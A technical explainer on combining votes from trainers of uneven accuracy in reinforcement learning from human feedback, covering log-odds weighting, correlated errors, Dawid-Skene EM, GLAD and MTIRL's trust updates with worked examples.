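Small errors in the listed accuracies often don't change the verdict. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2022) explains that a verdict depends only on which groups of voters can outvote which others, and slightly different weights often leave that unchanged. In the paper's example, five experts have accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The correct weights let the best expert decide alone, so the group is right 90% of the time. The paper then bases the weights on estimates of how often each expert would agree with a judge who is right only 60% of the time. The best expert's weight falls from 2.2 to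 0.32, yet the group is still right 89.8% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple majority.

The judge makes every weight far too small but ranks the experts correctly and places each one's accuracy on the correct side of one half. Placing an accuracy on the wrong side is a much worse error. If the fifth trainer's accuracy in the example above is listed as 0.7 instead of 0.3, the probability that the move was good drops from 0.72 to 0.32, and the verdict changes from good to bad. Yamagata and colleagues also ran their Pac-Man agent with the assumed accuracy fixed at 0.8, regardless of the trainer's real accuracy, and report a severe effect on performance where the assumption was wrong.

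Errors near 0 and 1 can also distort the weights badly, because log-odds grow without limit in either direction there. Listing a trainer at 0.65 instead of 0.60 adds 0.21 to the weight, but listing one at 0.95 instead of 0.90 adds 0.75. At exactly 1 the weight is infinite, and one vote overrules everyone else's. This can easily happen when accuracies are estimated from short track records. A trainer with a true accuracy of 0.7 has a 34% chance of getting three test questions out of three right, and would then be listed at 1 if accuracy is estimated as the fraction of correct answers. If two trainers listed at 1 disagree, the sum is infinity minus infinity, which Berend and Kontorovich count as an error.

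The probability attached to a verdict is more sensitive than the verdict itself to errors in the trainers' assumed accuracy. If five trainers with an assumed accuracy of 0.7 all say "good", the calculated probability that the move is good is 98.6%. If their accuracy is really 0.6, the verdict is the same but the probability is 88.4%. This matters for any system that uses the probability to decide which labels to trust.

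### Most moves are not the best move

Guo and colleagues ask each trainer whether the agent's move was the best one available, and by default they set the probability of "good" before the votes to one half. But if one of the four moves in a cell is best and the agent picks at random, that probability should be one quarter. This divides the odds of 2.57 to 1 in the five-trainer example by three, so the probability that the move was good becomes 0.46 and the verdict changes to "bad". With ten possible actions and one best, the probability would be 0.22.

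Uneven prior odds leave the trainers' weights unchanged but add a constant to the sum, so one side needs more than a bare majority. With five trainers at 0.7 and prior odds of 1 to 3, three "good" votes against two give the move a probability of only 0.44, so the system should require four. *Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) works out the required majority in general from the prior odds, the voters' ability and the group's size.

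Choosing the prior is harder than counting the moves. If the goal lies diagonally across an open stretch of the grid, two of the four moves may be equally good, and even odds are right for an agent that moves at random. As the agent improves, it also picks good moves more often, so the prior should rise during training. With known accuracies, the system can read the current figure off the votes. Trainers with accuracy p say "good" in a fraction q = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p) of cases, which gives

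π = (q − 1 + p) / (2p − 1)

If trainers with accuracy p = 0.7 approve 40% of the agent's moves, about a quarter of those moves are good. The formula isn't useful when p is near 0.5, because its denominator approaches zero. It also assumes that the trainers are equally accurate about good and bad moves.

### Generous trainers

Bayes' theorem can also handle the generous trainer described earlier, who says "good" to 95% of good moves and to 40% of bad ones. If a trainer says "good" with probability a after a good move and b after a bad move, the two answers get separate weights:

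a "good" adds ln(a/b), and a "bad" subtracts ln[(1 − b)/(1 − a)]

Here a "good" adds 0.87 and a "bad" subtracts 2.48. The ordinary rule would use the overall accuracy of 77.5% and give both answers a weight of 1.24. Suppose the prior odds are even and three trainers like this judge a move, with two saying "good" and one saying "bad". Under the ordinary rule, the "bad" cancels one "good", and the probability that the move was good is 0.775. With separate weights, the "bad" outweighs both "good" votes, and the probability is 0.32.

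Generous trainers also undermine the jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a version in which voters must do better than chance for each possible true answer. A juror, for example, must be right more often than wrong about guilty defendants and about innocent ones. A trainer who approves 95% of good moves and 60% of bad ones is right 67.5% of the time on average but only 40% of the time about bad moves. The majority of five such trainers approves a bad move 68% of the time, and a larger panel would approve it more often. Weighting "good" and "bad" votes separately still works, because a "bad" from such a trainer is rare and therefore informative.

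### Copied votes and shared mistakes

All these calculations multiply probabilities, which assumes that the trainers' errors are independent. Suppose five trainers who are each right 70% of the time all say "good", and the prior odds are even. The rule multiplies the odds by 7/3 five times, which gives 69 to 1, or 98.6%. But if four of the trainers merely copied the first, the true probability is only 70%, because the five votes contain one judgement.

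Copying can reverse the rule's conclusion as well as inflate its confidence. If one trainer says "good", two others copy that answer, and two more independently say "bad", the rule gives a 70% probability that the move was good. Only three of these judgements are independent, and two of them are "bad", so the correct probability is 30%.

A little copying is enough to cancel the advantage of a large group. In an example from Grofman and colleagues, everyone has an accuracy of 0.6, and each voter follows one opinion leader with probability 0.2 and otherwise decides alone. When the leader is right, each follower is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the majority of a large group is almost always right. When the leader is wrong, that probability is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, just under half, so the majority is almost always wrong. A majority vote among thousands of people is therefore right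 about 60% of the time, as often as the leader.

Trainers can also make the same errors without copying each other, as on the hard moves described earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, a shared way of looking at the problem, and shared distractions such as noise or heat among the common causes. On the grid, all the trainers might watch the same screen, where one cliff cell looks almost like floor.

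Suppose trainers are 80% accurate on nine moves out of ten and 30% accurate on the tenth, because something about it misleads people. Their average accuracy is 75%, and the independent model predicts that a majority of five will be right 89.6% of the time, but the actual figure is 86.4%. The gap widens with more trainers. A very large panel is almost always right about the clear moves and almost always wrong about the misleading ones, so its accuracy levels off at 90%, while the model's prediction approaches 100%.

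*Why Are Experts Correlated?* quotes a formula by which J experts whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to J/[1 + (J − 1)ρ] independent experts. At a correlation of 0.5, five experts are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of experts is equivalent to more than two. The formula concerns numerical estimates rather than yes-or-no votes, so it is only a rough guide here, but it suggests that looking for trainers who err in different places may help more than adding trainers who err in the same places.

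Even one trainer's repeated answers can be correlated. Yamagata and colleagues use a formula that treats each repeated answer about the same move as new evidence, so three "good" answers from a trainer with accuracy 0.8 multiply the odds that the move is good by 4³ = 64. This is correct for their simulated trainers if each answer is drawn independently, but not for a person who has misread the board and may repeat the same mistake.

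If the system knows how often trainers copy each other, it can discount their votes. Suppose each of the four other trainers in the unanimous example copies the first with probability one half. A follower then says "good" with probability 0.85 if the move is good and 0.65 if it is bad, so each following vote multiplies the odds by only 0.85/0.65, or about 1.31. The five "good" votes together give a probability of 87%, compared with 70% if the four always copy and 98.6% if all five vote independently. Grofman and colleagues give a similar correction for a bloc of identical votes. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the voters into blocs that are roughly independent of each other, finding the best rule for each bloc and its accuracy, and then weighting the blocs by log-odds.

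Both remedies require knowing who is likely to err together, which can't be worked out from individual accuracies alone. Sometimes no weighted vote is the best rule. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are independently right with probability r. A unanimous vote must therefore be wrong. With r = 0.9, the majority is right 81% of the time, and following split votes but reversing unanimous ones raises this to 82%.

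## Estimating each trainer's accuracy without an answer key

The log-odds rule requires each trainer's accuracy, but we can't estimate that from one trainer's votes alone. Suppose a trainer says "good" to 60% of the agent's moves. The trainer might be a perfect judge of an agent that moves well 60% of the time, or might be voting at random, with a 60% chance of "good". *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) explains that more data of the same kind will never separate such cases. With several trainers, we can also measure how often they agree.

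### What agreement reveals

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, describe each person by a *reliability* θ = 2p − 1, where p is the person's accuracy. A perfect trainer has a reliability of 1, a coin tosser 0, and a trainer who is always wrong −1. If two trainers i and j err independently, and each is as accurate about good moves as about bad ones, then

Cᵢⱼ = (share of moves on which they agree) − (share on which they disagree) = θᵢ θⱼ

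Suppose three trainers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so their reliabilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The first two agree on 74% of moves, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The three values of C are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Someone who sees only these figures can work backwards:

θ₁² = C₁₂ C₁₃ / C₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

The other two reliabilities cancel, leaving θ₁ = 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9. Two trainers aren't enough, because a C of 0.48 could also come from two people with accuracies of about 0.85. Bonald and Combes show that at least three trainers must do better or worse than a coin toss.

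The calculation is exact only if the agreement rates are exact. Over 100 moves, chance alone shifts an agreement rate by about five percentage points. If the second and third trainers agree on 53 moves instead of 56, C₂₃ is 0.06 and θ₁² comes out at 1.28, above its maximum possible value of 1. Less reliable trainers require many more moves. In Bonald and Combes' analysis, halving everyone's reliability multiplies the number of moves needed for a given precision by roughly 16. Missing answers also increase the number needed, since a comparison requires two answers to the same move. Trainers who answer one move in five need about 25 times as many moves as trainers who answer all of them.

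The method fails when one trainer copies another. Suppose trainer A has an accuracy of 0.6, B copies A, and C judges independently with an accuracy of 0.8. A and B always agree, and C agrees with each of them 56% of the time. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 1 for A and B, but only 0.56 for C, the most accurate of the three.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The usual method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, set out to estimate how often the people who fill in patient records make mistakes when nobody has the true answers. Their model gives each observer a separate set of error rates for each possible true answer. With two labels, each trainer has two error rates, which are enough to describe the generous trainer in the earlier examples. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence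 Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, study the simpler fixed-accuracy model, which gives each person a single accuracy.

Counting a trainer's correct answers requires knowing which moves were good, but working out which moves were probably good from the feedback depends on how accurate each trainer is. *Expectation-maximization*, or EM, starts with a guess at either the good moves or the accuracies, then repeatedly uses each to update the other.

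In the expectation step, the algorithm treats the current accuracy estimates as correct and uses the earlier Bayes calculation to find the probability yⱼ that move j was good. With even prior odds, each "good" from a trainer with accuracy p multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), and each "bad" divides them by the same factor.

In the maximization step, it takes these probabilities as true and recomputes each trainer's accuracy as the expected share of correct answers:

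pᵢ = average over all moves of (yⱼ if trainer i said "good", 1 − yⱼ if trainer i said "bad")

If a move is 80% likely to be good, a trainer who calls it "good" gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each move is to be good and estimating each trainer's accuracy until the estimates stop changing. After each round, the accuracies fit the votes at least as well as they did before. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure".

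### One round with four moves and three trainers

Suppose trainers A, B and C have judged four moves, with + for "good" and − for "bad".

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | − | − |
| B | + | + | − | + |
| C | − | + | − | − |
| Majority | + | + | − | − |

The majority verdicts are a natural first guess at the labels. A matches all four of them, and B and C match three each, so the first estimates are 1, 0.75 and 0.75. But an accuracy of 1 gives A's votes infinite weight, so they settle every move with certainty in the next expectation step, and the following maximization step again estimates A's accuracy as 1. Gao and Zhou point out that an estimate which reaches 0 or 1 stays there. They keep all estimates slightly away from 0 and 1, and mention a prior belief about the accuracies as an alternative.

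A simple prior of this kind adds one right and one wrong answer to each trainer's record. A's estimated accuracy becomes 5/6, and B's and C's become 4/6, or 2/3. A's vote now multiplies the odds by 5, and B's and C's votes each multiply them by 2. For move 1, B's and C's votes cancel, which leaves odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of 0.83 that the move was good. For move 2, the odds are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 to 1, or a probability of 0.95. The probabilities for moves 3 and 4 are 0.05 and 0.17.

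The next maximization step counts these probabilities as fractions of correct answers. A gets 0.83 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.83 = 3.57 out of 4, and including the two extra answers makes this 4.57/6, or 0.76. B and C drop to 0.65. After more rounds, the accuracies settle at about 0.66, 0.61 and 0.61. The verdicts never change, but the probability that move 1 was good falls to 0.66. That seems about right, because the record covers only four moves and A stands out only for having sided with the majority each time.

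EM can settle on a fit that is better than any nearby but not the best overall, so its starting values matter. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of the field, lists this as the method's main weakness and its speed on large data sets as a strength. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) takes its starting values from patterns of agreement, much as in the three-trainer calculation above, and proves that a single round of EM then reaches the best possible rate of error.

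Gao and Zhou construct a crowd made up mostly of people who answer at random. As this crowd grows, majority voting never becomes reliable, while the error of the Dawid–Skene method shrinks exponentially. But they also find that majority voting is more robust when the Dawid–Skene model's assumptions are wrong, for example about the kinds of mistakes people make.

### The mirror image

In the example, EM labeled moves 1 and 2 good and estimated that all three trainers were better than chance. The votes fit a second explanation equally well, in which moves 1 and 2 were bad, moves 3 and 4 were good, and the trainers' accuracies are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. A says "good" to move 1 with probability 5/6 under both explanations, either because the move is good and A is usually right or because the move is bad and A is usually wrong. Every other vote in the table is also equally likely under both, so collecting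 more votes would not show which explanation is correct. Swartz and colleagues call this a permutation-type nonidentifiability. An agent trained on the wrong explanation would learn to do the opposite of what it should.

The usual solution is to assume that trainers are mostly better than chance. Gao and Zhou average the estimated accuracies and reverse all the labels and accuracies if the average is not above one half. The result depends on the average rather than on how many trainers are better than chance. Trainers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 pass with an average of 0.57, although two of the three are worse than chance. Three trainers at 0.2 and two at 0.9 fail with an average of 0.48, which could happen if three of the five had confused the two buttons. The system would then estimate the three at 0.8 and the two at 0.1, and its verdicts would be wrong about 97% of the time. Deciding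 whether to reverse the estimates also takes a lot of data when the average is close to one half. In Bonald and Combes' hardest case, two good trainers exactly offset two adversarial ones, so the decision depends on many others who are barely better than chance.

A few known answers also remove the ambiguity. The two accounts give opposite labels to every move, so if the combined labels are 95% accurate up to reversal, a single known answer identifies the right account 95% of the time, and the majority of three does so 99% of the time. Measuring a trainer's accuracy from known answers alone would take far more, since even 20 test questions leave a typical error of about nine percentage points for a trainer who is right 80% of the time. On the grid, a step onto a cliff could serve as a known "bad". Known answers are not an option where no infallible judge exists or where one is too expensive,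 as Swartz and colleagues note of medical diagnosis and similar fields. They can also mislead if they are all easy, because a trainer may judge cliffs well and detours badly.

Knowing roughly what proportion of the agent's moves are good can also help. If one move in four is best and the agent picks at random, trainers with an accuracy of 0.7 will say "good" 40% of the time, while trainers with an accuracy of 0.3 will say it 60% of the time. But the proportion changes as the agent learns. Once the agent chooses well three times in four, trainers with an accuracy of 0.7 will say "good" 60% of the time, so a system that still assumes one in four will find that an accuracy of 0.3 fits their feedback better.

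The environment's own rewards are the remaining source of information. If an agent reaches the goal by going up, it has evidence, independent of any trainer, that "good" was the right feedback on that move. This evidence isn't available before the first reward arrives, or in an experiment like that of Guo and colleagues, where the trainers' feedback replaces the environment's rewards.

### Easy moves and hard moves

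A single accuracy per trainer ignores the fact that some moves are harder to judge than others. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, add a number for each item. Their model, *GLAD*, was built for people who label images, and it sets the probability that person i labels item j correctly at

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ βⱼ))

Here αᵢ is the person's ability and βⱼ, which is always positive, is the item's easiness. A trainer with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a move with an easiness of 1, but only 62% of the time when the easiness is 0.25. A trainer with an ability of zero guesses at random, and one with a negative ability is adversarial. The algorithm is again EM, except that the maximization step has to search numerically for the best abilities and easiness values.

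The log-odds weight of a vote is now αᵢβⱼ, so on a hard move every vote shrinks by the same factor. With even prior odds this can't change which side wins, although it does bring the probability closer to one half. The gain in accuracy comes from better estimates of ability. Whitehill and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with 50 labelers and 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone was perfect on the easy images. On the hard ones, good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad labelers 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, the Dawid–Skene method 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. (The paper gives the ratio as 25 good labelers to each bad one, but a majority vote would then almost never fail. The reported errors fit 25 bad to each good one.)

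Easy images make bad labelers look more accurate than they are on hard ones. Averaged over easy and hard images, a bad labeler is right 77% of the time and a good one 97.5%. Log-odds weights based on these averages give one good labeler about as much weight as three bad ones. On the hard images, where the votes differ, one good labeler should get as much weight as about 18 bad ones.

On real data the gain was smaller. Twenty workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 125 of the photographs, and the majority vote matched them on 115. When the researchers added artificial labelers who tended to give the wrong answer, the accuracy of the majority vote fell steeply, but GLAD detected these labelers and reversed their votes. GLAD avoids the mirror image through a prior that makes positive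 abilities more likely. Whitehill and colleagues report that the results hardly varied across 50 random starts, but they drew every starting ability from the range 0 to 4, so no run began near the mirror image.

More recent models estimate more than an item's difficulty. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) also estimates how sharply each item separates good raters from poor ones and how easy it is to guess. All these estimates have to come from the votes on that item. On the grid, if five trainers judge each move once, the model must infer both whether the move was good and how hard it was to judge from five votes. That is very little evidence unless many trainers judge the same moves or the system can group similar moves together.

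### The agent's own experience as evidence

In 2021, Yamagata and colleagues brought accuracy estimation into reinforcement learning by extending *Advise*, an algorithm from 2013. *Advise* multiplies the agent's own action probabilities by probabilities derived from one trainer's feedback, and it must be given the trainer's accuracy in advance. The extended version accepts several trainers and estimates each one's accuracy while the agent learns.

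Their agent also learns from the environment's rewards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Its policy turns action values into probabilities, so the higher an action's estimated value, the more often the agent takes it. Yamagata and colleagues use this probability as the prior probability that the action is the best one in its state. This prior, which comes from the agent's experience, replaces the even prior odds in the example with A, B and C.

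For each trainer, state and action, the system counts how often the trainer has said "right" (h⁺) and "wrong" (h⁻). It begins with an accuracy of 0.5 and repeats two steps. It first computes P₁, the probability that the action is the best one, from the agent's policy and the trainer's feedback. It then updates the accuracy:

C(s, a) = [P₁ h⁺ + (1 − P₁) h⁻] / (h⁺ + h⁻)

Suppose the agent's policy gives an action a probability of 0.7, and the trainer has called it right three times and wrong once, with no feedback on the other actions. At an accuracy of 0.5 the feedback has no weight, so P₁ is 0.7 and the new accuracy estimate is (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1)/4 = 0.6. At 0.6, the feedback raises P₁ to 0.84, which raises the accuracy estimate to 0.67. After a few more rounds the estimate settles at about 0.72.

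One action in one state says little about a trainer, so the system averages these figures as the agent moves around:

C ← C + α [C(s, a) − C], with α = λₛₐ / (λₛₐ + λ)

The step size α depends on how precise the new figure is (λₛₐ) compared with the running average (λ). If the average is 0.60 with a precision of 20, and a new figure of 0.80 has a precision of 5, then α is 0.2 and the average rises to 0.64. The precision of the average then becomes 0.98 × 20 + 5 = 24.6. The factor of 0.98 keeps α from shrinking towards zero, which would eventually stop the estimate from moving. If the new figures are all equally precise, α levels off at about 2%, so the estimate can still change when a trainer gets tired or improves.

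Yamagata and colleagues estimate the precision of a new figure by multiplying the number of answers the trainer has given in that state by the sum of the absolute action values there. The sum roughly indicates how much the agent has learned, since all the values start near zero. But a large value isn't necessarily accurate, and the researchers say this part needs improvement.

When rewards are sparse, this choice would make the method ignore its trainers when an agent on the grid most needs them. Until the agent sees a reward, its values are all zero, so α is also zero and every trainer's estimated accuracy stays at 0.5, where their votes have no effect. Once rewards arrive, an agent that has settled on a detour will count a trainer's correct objections as errors.

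Yamagata and colleagues mention that the people running the system can also use the estimates to investigate why a trainer appears unreliable. Sometimes they may find that the trainer is right and the reward function is wrong.

### The Pac-Man test

The test used a version of Pac-Man on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent gained 500 points for clearing the board and 10 for each pellet, and lost 500 for being caught by a ghost and 1 for each time step. Rewards were frequent, so the action values moved away from zero at once. The trainers were programs. Yamagata and colleagues first trained an agent for 10,000 games, until it always cleared the board, and then treated its preferred action as the right answer.

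Eight simulated trainers had accuracies spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, and each gave feedback 20% of the time. A move therefore received 1.6 answers on average, and about one move in six received none. Averaged over 200 runs of 2,000 games, the estimated accuracies all converged towards the true ones. The agent learned faster than both an agent without trainers and one that assumed an accuracy of 0.8 for every trainer.

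That last comparison is in effect between log-odds weights and a majority vote, because equal accuracies give equal weights. The eight trainers' average accuracy is only 0.55. If all eight voted on the same move, the majority would be right about 62% of the time, while a vote using log-odds weights based on the true accuracies would be right about 94% of the time.

The researchers also ran the agent with one trainer at a time. In those runs, as mentioned earlier, a trainer with an accuracy of 0.2 was as useful as one with 0.8 once the system had estimated the accuracy, and wrongly assuming an accuracy of 0.8 did serious harm.

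The 2021 estimator works in these single-trainer runs because it compares each trainer with the agent's experience, whereas the Dawid–Skene method needs other trainers for comparison. It also examines each trainer separately, so even if seven others disagree with a trainer, their disagreement has no direct effect on that trainer's estimate. The estimator gives each trainer one accuracy for the whole game, but Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating accuracy separately for groups of states, which could expose a trainer who is unreliable only in certain situations.

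### A range instead of a single figure

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) replaces this estimator with one that also uses the trainers' agreement. The new estimator keeps a *beta distribution* for each trainer, a curve over all possible accuracies whose shape depends on counts of right and wrong answers. The curve's average is the share of right answers, and the curve narrows as answers accumulate.

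The method, *variational inference*, alternates between two steps, much like EM. It first uses the current probability that each action is best to compute the expected number of right and wrong answers from each trainer, and adds these to the trainer's starting counts. It then recomputes the probability of each action from the agent's policy and all the trainers' votes, weighting each vote by the average of ln[p/(1 − p)] over the trainer's curve. If most trainers call an action right, its probability rises and the estimated accuracy of a trainer who called it wrong falls, even if the agent has learned nothing about that action from rewards.

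Erskine and colleagues expect the curves to make the estimates more robust when feedback is scarce. But a wider curve doesn't by itself make the system more cautious. A trainer with counts of 3 right and 1 wrong gets a weight of 1.5, while a trainer known to have an accuracy of 0.75 gets 1.1. Only the starting counts can protect against relying too heavily on short records.

For the validation, the researchers again simulated feedback in a 5-by-5 Pac-Man, now with two pellets and one ghost. They set the true accuracy at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2 and compared an agent that estimated it with one that always assumed 0.8. The agent that estimated did well at all four levels. The other did poorly when its assumption was wrong but got the best result of all when the true accuracy was 0.8. Knowing a trainer's accuracy therefore works better than estimating it, at least at 0.8, the only level where an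 agent started with the correct figure. The difference can be small, since Yamagata and colleagues had found in 2021 that their agent, which estimated accuracy, learned almost as fast as one that had the true figure.

The starting counts may be partly responsible for that drawback. In their grid experiments, Erskine and colleagues gave every trainer 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones before the first vote. This helps rule out the mirror image and lets the system use competent trainers immediately, but a wrong starting estimate is slow to correct. One of the four trainers in their later tests had an accuracy of 0.3. Even if the system could tell exactly which of this trainer's answers were right, it would need 200 answers to bring the estimate down from 0.9 to 0.5. Until then, it would count the trainer's votes in the wrong direction.

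## How MTIRL combines votes and updates trust

The Dawid–Skene method works on a finished table of votes, but MTIRL has to work while votes are still coming in. When the agent makes a new move on the grid, MTIRL must immediately combine the votes into a verdict, which becomes the agent's reward. It must then use the same votes to update its estimate of each trainer's reliability, without known answers or rewards from the environment. Guo and colleagues do this by combining the Bayes calculation with accuracy-weighted voting, the two rules that gave opposite verdicts in the earlier five-trainer example.

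### A record for each trainer

For each trainer, MTIRL tracks the amount of evidence that the trainer judges correctly (α) and incorrectly (β). Both numbers start at zero. They are usually not whole numbers, because a doubtful verdict adds less than one unit.

The system turns these counts into an estimated accuracy with *subjective logic*, an extension of probability theory for information from sources that may be unreliable. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* uses the word *opinion* for one person's belief about the world. An opinion contains a separate number for how much its holder doesn't know. In MTIRL the opinion concerns a trainer, and it consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u:

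b = α / (α + β + 2)

d = β / (α + β + 2)

u = 2 / (α + β + 2)

The three always add up to 1. The estimated accuracy, which Guo and colleagues call trustworthiness, is

t = b + a u

where the *base rate* a is the accuracy the system assumes before it has any evidence. With a = 0.5, a new trainer counts as a coin tosser, and the formula becomes t = (α + 1)/(α + β + 2). This amounts to adding one right and one wrong answer to each record, as in the EM example with trainers A, B and C.

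The 2 in the formulas is the weight of the base rate, so the starting assumption counts as much as two units of evidence. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) gives an example with a base rate of 0.9, two observations in favour and one against. The estimate is (2 + 2 × 0.9)/5 = 0.76, compared with 0.67 from the observations alone.

The uncertainty distinguishes trainers who have the same estimated accuracy but different amounts of evidence. A new trainer and a trainer with 50 units of evidence in their favor and 50 against both have an estimated accuracy of 0.5, but the new trainer's uncertainty is 1 and the other trainer's is about 0.02.

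Some specialists dispute parts of subjective logic, including its rule for merging opinions. MTIRL doesn't use that rule, and with a base rate of one half, its estimate equals the mean of an ordinary beta distribution, so the dispute matters little here.

### Two calculations from the same votes

Let G be the set of trainers who said "good" and B the set who said "bad". The Bayes calculation needs the probability of these votes if the move was good and if it was bad:

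L(good) = (product of tᵢ over G) × (product of 1 − tⱼ over B)

L(bad) = (product of 1 − tᵢ over G) × (product of tⱼ over B)

With π as the prior probability that the move is good, which is one half by default, the results are

P_Bayes(good) = π L(good) / [π L(good) + (1 − π) L(bad)]

P_Bayes(bad) = (1 − π) L(bad) / [π L(good) + (1 − π) L(bad)]

The weighted vote simply adds up the estimated accuracies on each side:

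P_vote(good) = (sum of t over G) / (sum of t over G and B)

P_vote(bad) = (sum of t over B) / (sum of t over G and B)

The 2022 paper's versions of these formulas can mislead anyone who programs MTIRL from them. Equations 7 and 8, which correspond to L(good) and L(bad), have a double product over every pair of one trainer from G and one from B. Read literally, this repeats a trainer's factor once for each trainer who voted the other way. In the five-trainer example, where one trainer with an accuracy of 0.9 says "good" and the other four say "bad", the repeated factors would raise the probability of "good" from 0.72 to more than 0.999. If all the trainers agreed, there would be no pairs, and the probability would stay at one half. The formulas make sense only with one factor per trainer, as above.

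The other problem is in equation 10, for P_vote(bad), which repeats the numerator of equation 9, for P_vote(good). This must be a misprint, because the paper also states that the final probabilities of "good" and "bad" add up to 1. A system that followed the printed version would always give "good" and "bad" equal probability. It would never learn anything about new trainers, because MTIRL gains evidence only when the two probabilities differ. *MADDM* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2023) reuses the decision rule in a system that chooses which paid advisers to consult on a series of yes-or-no decisions, with the sum over B as the numerator of P_vote(bad).

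### Blending the results and updating the records

MTIRL decides how much to rely on each calculation from the average uncertainty of the trainers who answered:

ū = (sum of u over G and B) / (number of trainers in G and B)

P(good) = (1 − ū) P_Bayes(good) + ū P_vote(good)

P(bad) = (1 − ū) P_Bayes(bad) + ū P_vote(bad)

The verdict is "good" if P(good) is larger than P(bad), and "bad" otherwise. Guo and colleagues use the blend because the Bayes calculation is more accurate when the estimates are good but easily goes wrong when they are not.

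The gap between the probabilities is the *confidence value*:

i = |P(good) − P(bad)|

The system then adds i to α for every trainer who agreed with the verdict and to β for every trainer who disagreed:

after a "good" verdict: α ← α + i for trainers in G, β ← β + i for trainers in B

after a "bad" verdict: β ← β + i for trainers in G, α ← α + i for trainers in B

A near-tie therefore changes the records very little, while a verdict with a confidence of 1 adds a full unit. The system then computes new estimates from the updated counts and uses them for the next vote.

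### The same votes with and without a track record

Suppose the five trainers from the earlier example have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the system has gathered 18 units of evidence on each. For the estimates to match these accuracies, the best trainer's counts must be α = 17 and β = 1, and the worst trainer's must be α = 5 and β = 13. The uncertainty for each trainer is 2/20 = 0.1.

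The agent makes a good move. The best trainer says "good" and the other four say "bad". The Bayes probability of "good" is 0.72 and the weighted vote's share is 0.281, so

P(good) = 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.281 = 0.676

The verdict is "good", with a confidence of 0.676 − 0.324 = 0.352. The best trainer's α rises by 0.352 to 17.352, and everyone else's β rises by the same amount.

Now suppose the same trainers cast the same votes but are all new, so every estimate is 0.5 and every uncertainty is 1. The Bayes calculation gives 0.5 whatever the votes, because it treats a trainer who is right half the time as providing no evidence. The weighted vote gives "good" a share of 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. With ū = 1, the blend consists entirely of the weighted vote, so the verdict is "bad" with a confidence of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The best trainer's estimate falls to 1/2.6 = 0.385, and the others' rise to 1.6/2.6 = 0.615.

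| True accuracy | Vote | Estimate before, 18 units | Estimate after | Estimate before, no evidence | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | good | 0.900 | 0.902 | 0.500 | 0.385 |
| 0.7 | bad | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.500 | 0.615 |
| 0.7 | bad | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.500 | 0.615 |
| 0.6 | bad | 0.600 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.615 |
| 0.3 | bad | 0.300 | 0.295 | 0.500 | 0.615 |

Guo and colleagues describe the weighted vote as a way to steady the system, but the system also needs it to start. A purely Bayesian version with the same starting estimates would have a confidence of zero on the first vote and add no evidence, so the same thing would happen on the second. The purely Bayesian method in their experiment must therefore have started some other way.

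### How an early majority teaches the wrong lesson

When MTIRL has no evidence about the trainers, it takes an ordinary majority vote, and its confidence is the winning margin divided by the number of votes. If the majority is wrong, MTIRL therefore lowers its trust in the trainers who were right and raises its trust in those who were wrong. In the example, the system now distrusts its best trainer and trusts its adversarial one.

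The mistake can compound. If the trainers split the same way on the next move, the confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.75 and the best trainer's estimate falls to 0.30, even though the votes are the only evidence for either verdict.

It can also fade quickly. Suppose instead that every trainer except the adversarial one is right on the next move. The verdict is correct, with a confidence of 0.49, and the best trainer's estimate recovers to 0.48. The adversarial trainer's estimate falls to 0.52, which is still slightly higher, but one more vote like this would reverse their order.

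With these five trainers, MTIRL is more likely to recover than not. The exact split in the example occurs on about one move in 44. The majority is wrong on 23% of moves, but better trainers still agree with it more often than worse ones do. The best trainer agrees with it on 78% of moves, the two at 0.7 on 76%, the one at 0.6 on 72%, and the adversarial trainer on 49%. So even evidence from a plain majority vote tends to rank the trainers correctly. Once their trust estimates begin to separate, the verdicts become more accurate and provide better evidence for later updates.

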